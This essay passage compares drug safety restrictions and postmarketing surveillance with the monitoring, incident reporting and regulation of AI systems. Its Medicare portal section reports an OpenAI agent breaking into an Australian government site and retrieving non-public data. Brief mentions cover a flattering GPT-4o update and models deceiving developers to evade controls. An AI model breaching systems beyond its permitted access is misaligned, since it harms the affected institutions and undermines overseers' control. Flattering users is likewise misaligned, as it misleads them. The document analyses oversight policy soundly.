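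Under an earlier safety program, Kaiser recorded every isotretinoin prescription electronically and documented a pregnancy test each time a pharmacy dispensed the drug. *A risk management program aimed at preventing fetal exposure to isotretinoin* found that testing rates improved but the share of patients with a fetal exposure stayed about the same, at 0.21% before the program and 0.23% after.

Contraception matters more, but iPLEDGE relies on patients to report it. In a chart review, *iPLEDGE Weaknesses* (2016) found so much disagreement in the data that it questioned whether the system can serve its purpose. A patient who isn't sexually active, or who uses one reliable method and sees no need for a second, has a strong incentive to give the answer required to get the drug, even if it is false. The database cannot detect this mild form of evasion.

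### Fast-acting fentanyl

Some fentanyl products dissolve in the mouth or are sprayed into the nose, and work within minutes. They treat sudden bursts of cancer pain in people who already take strong opioids around the clock and have become tolerant to them. Tolerant roughly means having taken the equivalent of at least 60 milligrams of oral morphine a day for a week. The same dose can stop the breathing of someone who isn't tolerant.

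From 2012, a shared ETASU program covered all the manufacturers. Prescribers and pharmacies had to be certified, and patients had to enroll. Before dispensing to an outpatient, the pharmacy's computer checked that the prescriber, the pharmacy and the patient were all in the system.

Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019) obtained nearly 5,000 pages of FDA documents on the program through a freedom of information request. *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl Products* reports analyses of insurance claims in which 35% to 55% of patients who received these products were not opioid-tolerant. Yet most prescribers who answered the program's surveys knew that only opioid-tolerant patients should receive them.

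The computer check explains much of the gap. It confirmed that a patient had enrolled, which is easy to verify but has little to do with her risk of a fatal fentanyl overdose. The program relied on the doctor's word for her opioid tolerance. In December 2020 the FDA required prescribers to document tolerance with each outpatient prescription and added a patient registry.

The program failed to confine the drug to the permitted group. It may still have had some effect, since nobody knows what share of patients would have lacked opioid tolerance without it. Claims data can also miss opioids that patients bought with cash, but this could hardly account for a third to half of all patients.

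The Lown Institute's *It's time to wake up from the REMS cycle* presents the REMS program as part of the reason fentanyl reached so many people it could harm. This overstates how much the program could matter, since most fentanyl deaths in those years involved illegally made powder and pills, which pharmacy checks could not control. The HHS Office of Inspector General reviewed documents from 2011 through 2017 on this program and the one for long-acting opioids. The title of its 2020 report described their effectiveness in the opioid crisis as "uncertain".

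### Clozapine

Clozapine often helps people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed. In a small share of patients, it also destroys neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, which can make an ordinary infection fatal. From its US launch in 1990, patients could get the drug only with a recent blood count, a rule doctors summed up as "no blood, no drug". In later years, patients needed a test weekly for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that.

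Reasonable evidence suggests that the rule saved lives. Honigfeld, Arellano and colleagues (1998), in *Reducing clozapine-related morbidity and mortality*, analyzed the manufacturer's registry of 99,502 patients over the first five years. They counted 382 cases of agranulocytosis, the most severe loss of these cells, and 12 deaths. Based on the trials before approval, they had expected up to 149 deaths. The comparison calls for caution because the manufacturer was involved, the expected figure came from older trials, and doctors may have become better at treating the infections. But the gap is very large, and it is easy to see how the rule could prevent deaths, since a doctor who sees a falling count can stop the drug before the patient gets sick.

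The FDA nonetheless ended the program in 2025. An advisory committee had voted 14 to 1 in November 2024 that reporting blood counts to the program was not necessary for safe use. The following February, the agency stopped expecting doctors, pharmacies and patients to take part, and in June it formally removed the requirement. It said that a REMS was no longer necessary to ensure that clozapine's benefits outweighed its risks, and that removing it would reduce the burden on the health system and improve access to the drug.

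The agency still recommends the blood tests on the schedule in the prescribing information, but pharmacies can now dispense clozapine without a result. After 35 years, psychiatrists knew the risk, and the requirement was also keeping the drug from patients who were in little danger. In a meta-analysis of clozapine-associated neutropenia, Myles and colleagues (2018) estimated that about 0.9% of patients developed severe cases and about 0.013% died from the condition. The risk peaked in the first month and became negligible after a year. Under the old rules, someone who had taken clozapine safely for ten years could still lose a month's supply because a laboratory result went missing.

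The FDA may have been right to drop the restriction even if it worked in the 1990s. It will take several years of data to establish whether patients still get their tests without it and whether deaths rise.

### Mifepristone in Canada and the United States

Mifepristone, taken with misoprostol, ends an early pregnancy. Canadian doctors could first prescribe it in January 2017, under restrictions that included special training and dispensing by physicians. In November 2017, Canada made it an ordinary prescription drug.

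*Abortion Safety and Use with Normally Prescribed Mifepristone in Canada* (Schummers, Darling and colleagues, 2022) used health records for the whole population of Ontario to compare 195,183 abortions from 2012 through 2016 with 84,032 between November 2017 and March 2020. The share of abortions done with medication rose from 2.2% to 31.4%. The rate of severe adverse events went from 0.03% to 0.04%, and the rate of complications from 0.74% to 0.69%. After adjusting for existing trends, the researchers found no material change in either rate. They also found an increase of less than a tenth of a percentage point in pregnancies that continued to delivery after an attempted abortion.

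The study had enough cases to be informative, unlike the isotretinoin cohort, and it makes an increase in severe events of more than about 3 in 10,000 unlikely. Its main comparison was between a period when mifepristone was not for sale, and almost all abortions were surgical, and a later period when any doctor could prescribe it normally. The ten months of restricted use fell outside that comparison, so the study did not compare the drug with and without restrictions, although people often say it did. Abortion in Ontario remained about as safe in the later period, and from that one can infer that the restrictions were not protecting patients from a large danger.

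American evidence supports the same conclusion. Healio (2024) reported on a study of patients who had an in-person assessment with a clinician and then received the pills from a mail-order pharmacy. There were few adverse events, and none were related to the mail-order dispensing. Since every patient was assessed in person, the study provides little evidence about prescribing by video or phone.

The US mifepristone program has three requirements left: prescriber certification, pharmacy certification and an agreement form that patients sign. Researchers have now tested the form in a randomized trial, which is rare for a REMS requirement. The trial record on Syfrah lists 637 participants, who took a test on medication abortion either before or after reading and signing the form. RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection* reports that the two groups were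 equally knowledgeable. This is direct evidence that the form does not achieve its purpose, at least if its purpose is to inform patients. It may still have a legal use as a record of consent.

There is pressure both to loosen and to tighten the remaining restrictions on mifepristone. In their *Citizen Petition* (2025), three medical societies, ACOG, SMFM and SFP, asked the FDA to remove the program entirely. In July 2026 a federal judge in Virginia, Robert Ballou, found that the FDA's own safety review did not support the restrictions and sent them back to the agency. Talking Points Memo's *Federal Judge Rules That FDA’s Mifepristone Restrictions Are Excessive, Unscientific and Unlawful* quotes his comparison of death rates, which were 0.65 per 100,000 medication abortions and 2 per 100,000 patients given penicillin, a drug with no REMS. He also noted that the FDA put no such conditions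 on mifepristone when it approved the drug for Cushing's syndrome, a hormonal disorder, at a higher dose and for longer use.

Louisiana wants tighter rules on mifepristone. In 2023 the FDA let certified prescribers and pharmacies send the drug by mail without an in-person visit, and the state argues that this undermines its abortion ban. In September 2025 the FDA announced that it would re-examine the 2023 decision, citing a "lack of adequate consideration" behind the earlier approvals and recent studies that raised safety concerns (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

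The 2023 rules were still in force in October 2026. A federal appeals court had ordered the in-person requirement restored, but the Supreme Court blocked that order on May 14 until the justices deal with the case again, according to KFF's *Supreme Court Leaves Mifepristone Access Unchanged- For Now* (2026). In October, the FDA expected to complete its safety study by mid-December and report by March 2027, and it would decide on new restrictions only after that, according to *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue into next year* (Perrone, 2026).

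### What the reviews found

The Inspector General's office reviewed the whole system in 2013. The FDA had approved 199 programs by the end of 2011, and 32 of them included elements to assure safe use (ETASU). For 49 programs, the office examined the manufacturer's latest assessment and the FDA's evaluation of it.

| FDA's verdict | Programs with ETASU | Programs built on letters to doctors | Programs built on patient leaflets | All programs |
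|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met every goal | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Missed at least one goal | 8 | 10 | 3 | 21 |
| Could not tell | 8 | 5 | 4 | 17 |
| No verdict given | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Programs reviewed | 19 | 19 | 11 | 49 |

Of the 49 programs, seven succeeded and the FDA found that 21 fell short of their goals, which leaves 21 in neither group. The goals were often about knowledge. In 14 of the 21 programs that fell short, patients knew too little about the risks, and in 12, prescribers did. Patients who are unsure about a warning may still come to no harm if the doctor orders the right tests, and a program could meet every educational goal without preventing a single injury.

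For the other 21 programs, the answer was unknown. Nearly half of the 49 assessments lacked information that the FDA had asked for, such as how many pharmacies had lost their authorization for breaking the rules. The FDA could not punish manufacturers for leaving it out, because its assessment plans are not legally binding. Of the 22 deficiencies that reviewers had noted in earlier assessments, 19 appeared again in the next round.

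Congress also requires the FDA to evaluate the ETASU of at least one drug every year, for both safety and burden. By the end of 2011 the agency had done this only once, for isotretinoin, and it had no figures on use before the program for comparison. In its *REMS Update*, a month after the Inspector General's report, the FDA listed a "lack of sufficient data to determine whether REMS are effective" among its challenges.

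Boudes searched the FDA's website and the medical literature for data on 42 ETASU programs that the FDA had issued or changed between December 2011 and 2015. He found none demonstrating that the programs had improved drug safety. That evidence supports his conclusion that their effect is "still not documented", though he acknowledges that companies and the FDA may hold unreleased results.

Boudes did find a few studies of single programs. One, by the manufacturer of the cancer drug lenalidomide, reported no pregnancies and concluded that its program prevented fetal exposure. Boudes points out elsewhere in the review that multiple myeloma, a main use of such drugs, rarely affects women young enough to become pregnant, so few pregnancies would be likely even without the program. Another study tested doctors who had taken a course on opioid prescribing. Their share of correct answers rose from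 60% to 84% right after the course, but in a smaller group retested two months later, the gain had shrunk to 9 points.

The review is more persuasive on the programs' burden and inconsistency. Four drugs for pulmonary arterial hypertension, a rare disease of the lung's blood vessels, carried a similar risk of birth defects, yet each had its own program and procedures. Topiramate, which can also cause birth defects, needed a REMS when combined with another drug for weight loss, but not when doctors prescribed it for migraine, which mostly affects women of childbearing age. The FDA had revised each program an average of 3.3 times.

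Companies can also use a restriction to their advantage. The maker of a generic drug needs samples of the original for the comparison required for approval, and some brand-name companies refused to sell them, citing their REMS. Worthy opposed bills that would have forced them to sell, because she thought this would weaken protections against serious harm (*Don't sell out safety*, 2016). Congress passed such a law in 2019. It lets generic makers obtain samples under FDA-approved safety conditions, which seems a fair answer to her concern.

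More recent work has not changed the verdict. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* calls the evidence mixed. It counts 63 drugs or drug classes with a REMS in May 2023, 59 of them with ETASU, so the leaflet-only programs have largely ended and the demanding ones remain. *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* likewise finds that little is known about whether ETASU programs lead to safer use or better health. *REMS Logic Model* (Toyserkani, Robottom and Morrato, 2025), written by two FDA officials and an academic, proposes a framework for building drug safety programs into clinical practice. The framework could help with new programs, but older ones would still lack a baseline.

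### Why some programs changed behavior

The programs that most clearly changed behavior required the pharmacy to check the key safety condition each time it dispensed the drug. Clozapine's program required a recent blood count, and Kaiser's isotretinoin program documented a pregnancy test with each dispensing. The fentanyl program checked enrollment but relied on the doctor's word that the patient met the key safety condition. SMART's stickers also relied on the doctor's word.

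Unenforced instructions did worse. Bosentan, a drug for pulmonary arterial hypertension, can damage the liver, and its program called for monthly tests. *Adherence to risk evaluation and mitigation strategies (REMS) requirements for monthly testing* looked for those tests in insurance claims and found signs that doctors and patients did not fully comply, even though the program was one of the most elaborate the FDA had approved. What doctors learn in a training course also fades within months.

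Changing behavior reduces harm only if the behavior controls the harm. Blood counts give a psychiatrist time to stop clozapine, but by the time a dermatologist sees a positive pregnancy test, exposure to isotretinoin has probably already occurred. Preventing that exposure depends on contraception, and most methods rely on what the patient does at home. Implants and intrauterine devices are exceptions because a clinician inserts them and can confirm that they are in place. A program that made those methods free and easy to get would address the cause of most exposures, and it could require less of the patients who chose them.

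## How surveillance after release finds harms and triggers restrictions

The blood tests for clozapine and the pregnancy tests for isotretinoin address dangers doctors knew about when the programs began. Other side effects are too rare for a trial to reveal. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 participants has about a 26% chance of including even one case. Regulators use postmarketing surveillance to find such harms once many more people are taking the drug. AI companies also release products to millions of people after limited testing. But most surveillance of these products happens inside the companies, and the laws requiring them to report harm are very new.

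### From one report to a restriction

If a woman in the United States faints a week after starting a new pill, she and her doctor may report it to the FDA, but they don't have to. The manufacturer must report any serious reaction that the label doesn't mention within 15 calendar days of learning about it. A report requires only a suspicion that the pill caused the reaction, not proof, because the first cases of a new side effect often look like coincidences.

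A single report of fainting is weak evidence against a drug, since people faint for many reasons. Analysts search all the reports for drugs and reactions that appear together more often than expected, a step known as signal detection. If a signal seems plausible, researchers turn to insurance claims and medical records, where they can count everyone who took the drug and compare how often they fainted with how often similar patients who took something else did. The FDA does this through Sentinel, a network of insurers and health systems that run the agency's queries on their own records and return summary results.

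The FDA then decides whether to take no action, add a warning, require a REMS or press for withdrawal. The last step is to check whether the decision had any effect.

Cisapride, a heartburn drug that the FDA approved in 1993, went through most of these steps. Reports of dangerous heart rhythms soon followed, many of them in patients who also took certain antibiotics or antifungal drugs, which slow the body's removal of cisapride. The FDA added a prominent warning in 1995 and strengthened it in June 1998. In a study published in *JAMA* in December 2000, Smalley and colleagues used the records of three groups of patients to compare prescribing in the year before the 1998 warning with the year after. The share of cisapride users who should not have been taking the drug, according to its label, fell from 26% to 24% in one group, 30% to 28% in another and 60% to 58% in the third.

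By the end of 1999, the FDA had received 341 reports of heart rhythm problems in people taking cisapride, including 80 deaths. In March 2000 the manufacturer announced that it would end ordinary sales that July. After that, patients could get the drug only through a limited-access program with medical entry criteria. The restriction came about seven years after approval. Warnings had been in place for five of those years, but many doctors did not follow them.

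### The proportional reporting ratio

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is one of the simplest tools for signal detection. It divides the share of one drug's reports that mention a certain reaction by the same share for all other drugs in the database. To calculate it, an analyst sorts every report into one of four cells, based on whether it involves the drug and whether it mentions the reaction.

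| | Reports of this reaction | Reports of any other reaction |
|---|---|---|
| This drug | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Suppose the database has 400 reports about the new pill, of which 20 mention fainting (a = 20, b = 380). It also has 9,600 reports about other drugs, of which 100 mention fainting (c = 100, d = 9,500). Fainting appears in 5% of the pill's reports and about 1.04% of the others, so the ratio is 4.8.

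Evans, Waller and Davis described the method in 2001. They looked for a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports of the reaction, and a result of at least 4 on a chi-squared test, which checks whether chance could easily explain the difference. The three-report minimum matters because a pill with 20 reports, one of them about fainting, would also have a ratio of 4.8.

All four cells count reports instead of patients, so that figure does not mean the pill makes fainting 4.8 times as likely. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. At that rate, the 20 reports would represent about 333 people who fainted. If 33,000 people took the pill, that is about 1 in 100, and if 3.3 million took it, about 1 in 10,000. The ratio is 4.8 either way, because the calculation does not include the number of users.

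Publicity can also change the PRR. If a news story about the pill prompts 20 more patients to report old fainting spells, the ratio rises to 9.1 even though the pill is no more dangerous. The ratio can just as easily be too low. If the pill also upset many people's stomachs, so that b was 1,980 instead of 380, the ratio would be 0.96 and the analyst would see no signal. The PRR is useful for deciding what to investigate, but only a study that counts users can estimate the risk.

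### What AI providers can see

The provider of a hosted model can monitor how its product is used far more closely than a drug company can, because every request passes through its servers. Safety classifiers check exchanges as they occur, and other software looks for patterns across accounts, as Anthropic did when it traced thousands of accounts to a few companies that were copying Claude. Staff may read flagged conversations, then warn a user, close an account or tighten a limit. The provider needs nobody's permission, so it can restrict use within minutes of detecting a problem.

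An AI company rarely learns what happens after a conversation. If a man follows a chatbot's bad advice about his heart medicine and ends up in the hospital, the conversation may look ordinary, and his doctor has no routine way of telling the company. Drug surveillance usually starts with someone who has been hurt, so it can find harms that nobody thought to look for, while a classifier mostly finds the kinds of conversation its designers had in mind.

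Outsiders know little about what this monitoring finds. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reviewed what the companies had published by late 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly described cases of misuse, and Anthropic also gave some figures on banned accounts and appeals. Meta had no such reports on its frontier models. The institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Members of the Frontier Model Forum had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but it was unclear how they used the agreement. Because the companies choose which cases of misuse to describe, nobody can calculate a rate of harm from those cases.

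### User reports and public databases

Users can report a bad answer through a button or a support form, or complain in public. In April 2025 many ChatGPT users complained that an update to GPT-4o had made it excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In its reply to the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI cited this as a successful use of its ability to reverse a release worldwide. It said it could also restrict particular functions, such as a model's use of tools. Z.ai reported that it could restore an earlier model everywhere within 12 hours and had held at least one full emergency drill in the previous year.

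Flattery was relatively easy to detect through user reports because many people noticed it and found it annoying. Someone whom a chatbot is drawing into a delusion is much less likely to report it. A doctor or relative might notice a change in someone taking a drug and report it, but they usually can't see a person's private chats.

Public databases gather incidents from many companies. The AI Incident Database has been open since 2020, and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects cases from the news. Researchers can use them to find earlier examples of a failure. An analyst could also calculate a PRR from them, with AI products in place of drugs, but the result would be hard to trust. Publicity distorts the number of drug reports too, but a case may never enter these databases unless a journalist has written about it, so harms that are common, private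 and dull will be missing.

### What the law requires

The main legal duties to report AI incidents are in the European Union, California and New York.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | 2 to 15 days | August 2, 2026, with little effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | August 2, 2025 |
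| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |

Article 72 of the AI Act is the closest of these to drug surveillance. It requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, to collect and analyze data on how the system performs throughout its life. Under Article 73, the provider must report deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 for a death and 2 for a disruption of infrastructure.

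An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that the EU already regulates. But the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* delays only parts of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, so they have formally applied since August 2, 2026. They will probably have little effect before December 2027, because the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed.

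The amendment did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Providers of the most capable models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, although the European Commission could not fine them until August 2026. The voluntary Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines of 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the company must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, followed by a final report within 60 days. Signatories must also follow news reports, research and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act's reporting duty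 still applies to it.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower. It covers catastrophic harm, a theft of model files or a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Members of the public can report them too. The state keeps the reports confidential and will publish anonymized summaries from 2027. New York's final law is largely based on California's but sets a shorter deadline for reporting.

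China's 2023 rules require companies to remove unlawful content, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Companies must also report any misuse by users. These duties concern illegal content more than injuries.

A drug company has to report suspected harms, while most of these AI laws require a report only after severe harm or something close to it. Regulators will therefore receive a few serious cases, not the thousands of minor, doubtful reports that signal detection needs. A chatbot that slightly worsened many people's eating disorders might never produce a reportable incident.

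### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health agency. Early on June 19, Australian time, it got into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

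OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

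OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach and 29 more to tell anyone in Australia, and the news took another nine to reach the prime minister's office. A reporting deadline would mainly have shortened the 29 days. If the European code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach had applied from August 12, OpenAI would have had to report by August 17, more than three weeks earlier than it did. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days. The Australian government was responsible for much of the final delay, though OpenAI's choice of a public mailbox also contributed.

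The damage was apparently small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy. But the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. Services Australia didn't know about the flaw for 12 weeks, and anyone else who discovered it in that time could have used it too.

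Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the form of the notice, according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologized on September 29 and promised an Australian task force.

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on an AI incident blog, notes that the review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting. The government also plans to create a dedicated regulator that can impose "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026) and to introduce legislation in 2027.

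Two of the other recommendations could conflict. One is to explore legal protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, and the other is to consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. OpenAI discovered the breach by searching old records, and a company that fears prosecution has less reason to search. Australia could reduce this conflict by giving legal protection to prompt disclosures and penalizing concealment.

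### Who reports, who knows and who can act

| Question | Medicines in the United States | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | Manufacturers, on suspicion | Developers of the most capable models and, in the EU, providers of high-risk systems, mostly after severe harm |
| Who sees the data? | The FDA sees the reports, and the public sees a version without patients' names | The provider sees nearly everything, and authorities see individual incidents |
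| Who knows the number of users? | Researchers can estimate it from prescriptions and insurance claims | The provider, if it hosts the model |
| Who outside the company can order a restriction? | The FDA | The European Commission and national authorities in the EU, but no authority under the California and New York laws |

AI providers are better placed than drug companies to calculate a rate of harm, because they can count accounts, conversations and minutes of use, while a drug company does not know who took its pills. A provider could publish, for example, how many conversations about suicide its model handled in a month and how many replies broke the provider's rules. The number of accounts only roughly indicates the number of people, and nobody can count the users of an open-weight model. For hosted models, though, the main obstacle to good rates is that companies do not publish these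 figures.

In the EU, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and since August 2026 it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. California and New York can seek fines for violations of their reporting laws, but those laws don't let them restrict a model. When the US government wanted to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June, it used export controls, which were not designed for that purpose.

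AI medical devices are an exception, because the FDA regulates them. It had authorized almost 1,000 by January 2025, according to *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), which recommends that hospitals repeatedly check how the devices perform locally. The FDA can order a manufacturer to collect data on a device already on sale. But *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) notes that the agency considers this authority limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely.

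Coleman and Pencina propose that hospitals with the same device pool their results in a registry. For devices that adapt to new data, the hospitals would also rerun the manufacturer's original tests, often at first and then less often if the results stayed stable. Comparing hospitals could reveal a device that works well in one city and badly in another, where patients or procedures differ. The registry would also collect malfunctions that hurt nobody, which most AI incident laws leave out. But participation would be voluntary, and the manufacturer of an unreliable device has the least reason to join. Coleman and Pencina argue that fear of lawsuits would persuade manufacturers to join, but they have no pilot results to support this.

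### The privacy cost of monitoring conversations

A drug report typically contains a patient's age, sex, medicines and symptoms, while a chatbot conversation may also reveal an affair, debts or thoughts about dying. Even an accurate monitoring system exposes many innocent people. Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 involve a serious danger. A classifier that catches 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless ones would flag 900 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. Staff who reviewed every flagged conversation would read about 111 harmless ones for each dangerous one. Many of the harmless conversations would come from people writing about illness, abuse or crime for good reasons, and some of these people would stop asking for help if they knew that strangers might read their messages.

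Without monitoring, a provider may never learn what its system has done. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it still had records of the agent's work almost two months later. It could not have reviewed the work of a customer with zero data retention in the same way.

The records that revealed the Medicare breach came from OpenAI's own evaluation and training runs and contained nothing customers had confided. A provider can keep complete records of its internal agents and search them regularly with little loss of anyone's privacy. Monitoring these agents is the easiest part of the problem, and OpenAI was too slow at it. For customers' agents, a log of the commands they ran and the sites they contacted would often be enough to detect a break-in. Such a log is usually less personal than a chat, although it may reveal business secrets.

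Companies can also study conversations without having staff read them. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system in which a model summarizes conversations and groups similar ones. Analysts see only descriptions of groups above a minimum size, just as Sentinel's analysts see summaries instead of individual records. This works for common harms, such as a type of medical question that the company's chatbot often answers badly. It won't find one person planning a poisoning, because that person's conversations would fall below the minimum group size.

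For rare and severe dangers, a provider therefore has to let staff read some individual conversations. The case for this is strong when a classifier finds signs of a planned attack but weak when the suspected offense is a minor breach of company rules. A provider could limit the intrusion by deleting harmless conversations soon after review and letting an outside auditor check what staff read. It could also publish how many conversations staff read and how many were dangerous, so users could see whether the real ratio was closer to 111 to 1 or 5 to 1.

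## Where the comparison with drugs holds and where it fails

On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering a process in which companies would release AI models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually mean this kind of approval, where a regulator decides whether a company may release a product at all. Drug safety programs set conditions on how people may use a product already on sale. A country could adopt either without the other, and many arguments against approval don't apply to conditions of use.

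### The American debate in 2026

Four weeks after Hassett's remark, President Trump signed an order on early government access to the most capable models. The framework is voluntary, and the order authorizes no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the review period before release is 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

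The article argues that review should be mandatory at least for cybersecurity, where test results are fairly objective because a model either exploits a vulnerability or doesn't. It adds that a voluntary system cannot bind a reckless developer. But measuring a model's ability does not determine how much ability is too much. In the Fable 5 dispute later that month, Anthropic accepted that its model had found real vulnerabilities but denied that this was dangerous.

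The government still restricted models after it decided against requiring approval. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Fable 5.

The idea of approval has since returned. In October, Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wanted an FDA-style system. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, says he would make developers prove to independent evaluators that their products are safe, and thinks governments may have only a year or two to prepare. Another model under discussion is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration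 could soon agree on something similar. FINRA mainly supervises how firms and brokers behave, so a body like it might be better suited to setting access tiers than to judging whether a model is safe.

### What supporters would borrow

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British discussion paper based partly on interviews with 20 experts, compares large general-purpose models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. It recommends copying four features of the FDA's approach: scrutiny that increases with risk and novelty, contact with developers from an early stage, wide powers to obtain information, and a burden of proof on the developer. Regulators would apply these when deciding whether to approve a model for release.

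The institute also acknowledges the drawbacks. Compliance is expensive, which favors large companies. The FDA judges products for narrow uses, whereas a general-purpose model has too many uses to list. Regulators also rely on the industry for expertise.

One of its recommendations would give developers, companies that deploy models and sites that host model files a legal duty to restrict, suspend or retire a model if harmful effects, misuse or security weaknesses arise after release. As worded, the duty has no threshold of severity. Every popular model is misused to some extent, so a regulator would have to decide how much misuse should trigger the duty and which of the three responses it requires.

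*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, calls an FDA for AI "a blunt metaphor" and takes no position on whether to create an agency. It finds the FDA's methods most useful for particular applications, such as hiring software, because a regulator can test whether a product does a specific job safely. It also argues that regulators should demand evidence of benefits, which AI policy has mostly neglected. That evidence matters for restrictions too, because nobody can judge the burden of losing a function without knowing its benefits.

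The institute is less encouraging about the period after release, because the FDA's power is greatest when a company needs permission to sell and drops significantly once the product is on the market. Doctors and insurers then act as a second safeguard by refusing to prescribe or pay for a drug they distrust.

In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky, of the Future of Life Institute, argues for acting early because acting late is difficult, and asks how anyone could "recall bytes" when something goes wrong. That is a good question about open-weight models. Hosted models, however, can be withdrawn faster than drugs. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 within hours, and no drug company could retrieve its pills from people's homes that quickly.

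### Why Carpenter and Ezell see a weak fit

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires tests and then uses the results to decide whether a company may go ahead. Both parts are necessary because the regulator needs the test results to justify a refusal, and its power to refuse gives companies a reason to do the tests properly.

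Drug regulation depends on conditions that people rarely notice. The regulator can identify the product because it is a particular molecule. The regulator also knows which companies make drugs and can see that they are running trials. The possible harms are mostly familiar, such as liver damage, and common enough to study statistically. Insurance and policing make it hard to sell an unapproved drug on a large scale.

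Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. People can alter a released model by training it further or connecting it to other software, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. The worst harms have never happened, so nobody can estimate their probability from past cases. A model can be dangerous before anyone sells it, because someone could steal its files, whereas a failed drug usually does no harm in storage. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the two greatest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

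They leave open the possibility of approval. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that outsiders may be able to detect it, and high costs may keep the number of developers small. Drug regulation also took decades to develop. The 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but not block new ones. Congress required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962.

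Several of these obstacles are smaller for conditions of use, because a regulator restricting a released model knows which product it is and who runs it, and may have a record of actual harm. But AI products still change. Data from thousands of patients who took the same molecule can be pooled, while reports about one chatbot may concern a dozen versions with different instructions and tools.

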